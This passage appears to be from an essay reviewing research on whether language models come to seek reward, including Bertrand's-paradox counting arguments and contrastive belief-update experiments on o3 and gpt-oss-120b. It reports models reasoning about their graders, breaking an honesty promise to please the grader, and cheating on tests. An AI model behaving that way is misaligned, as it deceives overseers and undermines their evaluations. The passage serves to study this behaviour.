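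*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a middle position, based on Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the chance that a straight line drawn at random across a circle, from edge to edge, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. The chance is therefore undefined until we say how the line is chosen. Similarly, the share of possible minds that are friendly depends on how we list the possible minds.

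A critic replied that friendly minds would be a tiny fraction of the minds on almost any list. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and compared it with biology. The author supposes that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how people train these systems.

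The addition experiment shows that counting alone fails to predict what a network learns. It doesn't show that training favours what people intend, because the new problems were of the same kind as the training problems and the intended rule was simple. In the original CoinRun levels, the simple rule was "go right", and every run learned it. The rival goals worth counting are those that are about as simple as the intended goal and earn at least as much reward. Seeking reward could be one, since that single aim covers every task.

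### Do current models seek reward?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies models that reason about how people score or monitor them. In OpenAI's o3, this reasoning became more common during a part of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. According to OpenAI, the increase appeared in tests of ability, tests of alignment and games. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that successful cheating remained very rare over the same period, and that such reasoning is not harmful in itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical essay, questions the pair's interpretation of their transcripts. Turner likewise warns that a model may mention reward because it has read about AI systems that do, or because "reward" is a convenient word for doing well.

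A better test changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way round. Then

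gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the users prefer it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried documents about only one party, but the models inferred that everyone else shared that party's preference. To check the final method, they trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on a set of short programming tasks.

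They then applied it to two versions of o3 saved during the same kind of training, again without safety training. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
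|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

As training went on, the model also sided with the grader more in choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, though the trend was stronger on some sets than on others. Its choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less. Oddly, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than it had before reading either. The team suspects the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

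These results support Cotra's expectation that more training brings a model closer to pursuing reward. They also fit Turner's revised view that training can strengthen reasoning about reward that is there from the start. They don't meet Turner's strict test, because breaking a promise to complete a task is not interfering with the reward signal. In the terms of the behavioural selection model, they count against a patchwork of drives that doesn't include pleasing the grader. They don't separate a reward-seeker from a schemer, since either would follow the grader while being graded. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish the two.

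Another of their experiments suggests that cheating and reward-seeking are linked. They compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. A fake repair doesn't prove that a model seeks reward, but rewarding such repairs may make it start seeking reward.

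Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 reasons about graders internally without mentioning them. Anthropic also found that suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Cheating on evaluations has also continued in models released in 2026.

The evidence is weakest for models that have finished safety training. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noticed that the released o3 scored lower than versions saved during training. Safety training is a likely reason, since it may have made the model's behaviour depend less on what its grader rewards. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training might only teach a model what graders reward in certain situations. The contrastive test could help distinguish these two possibilities,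 because a model that had merely learned that graders reward honesty should start breaking promises again once new documents teach it that they don't.
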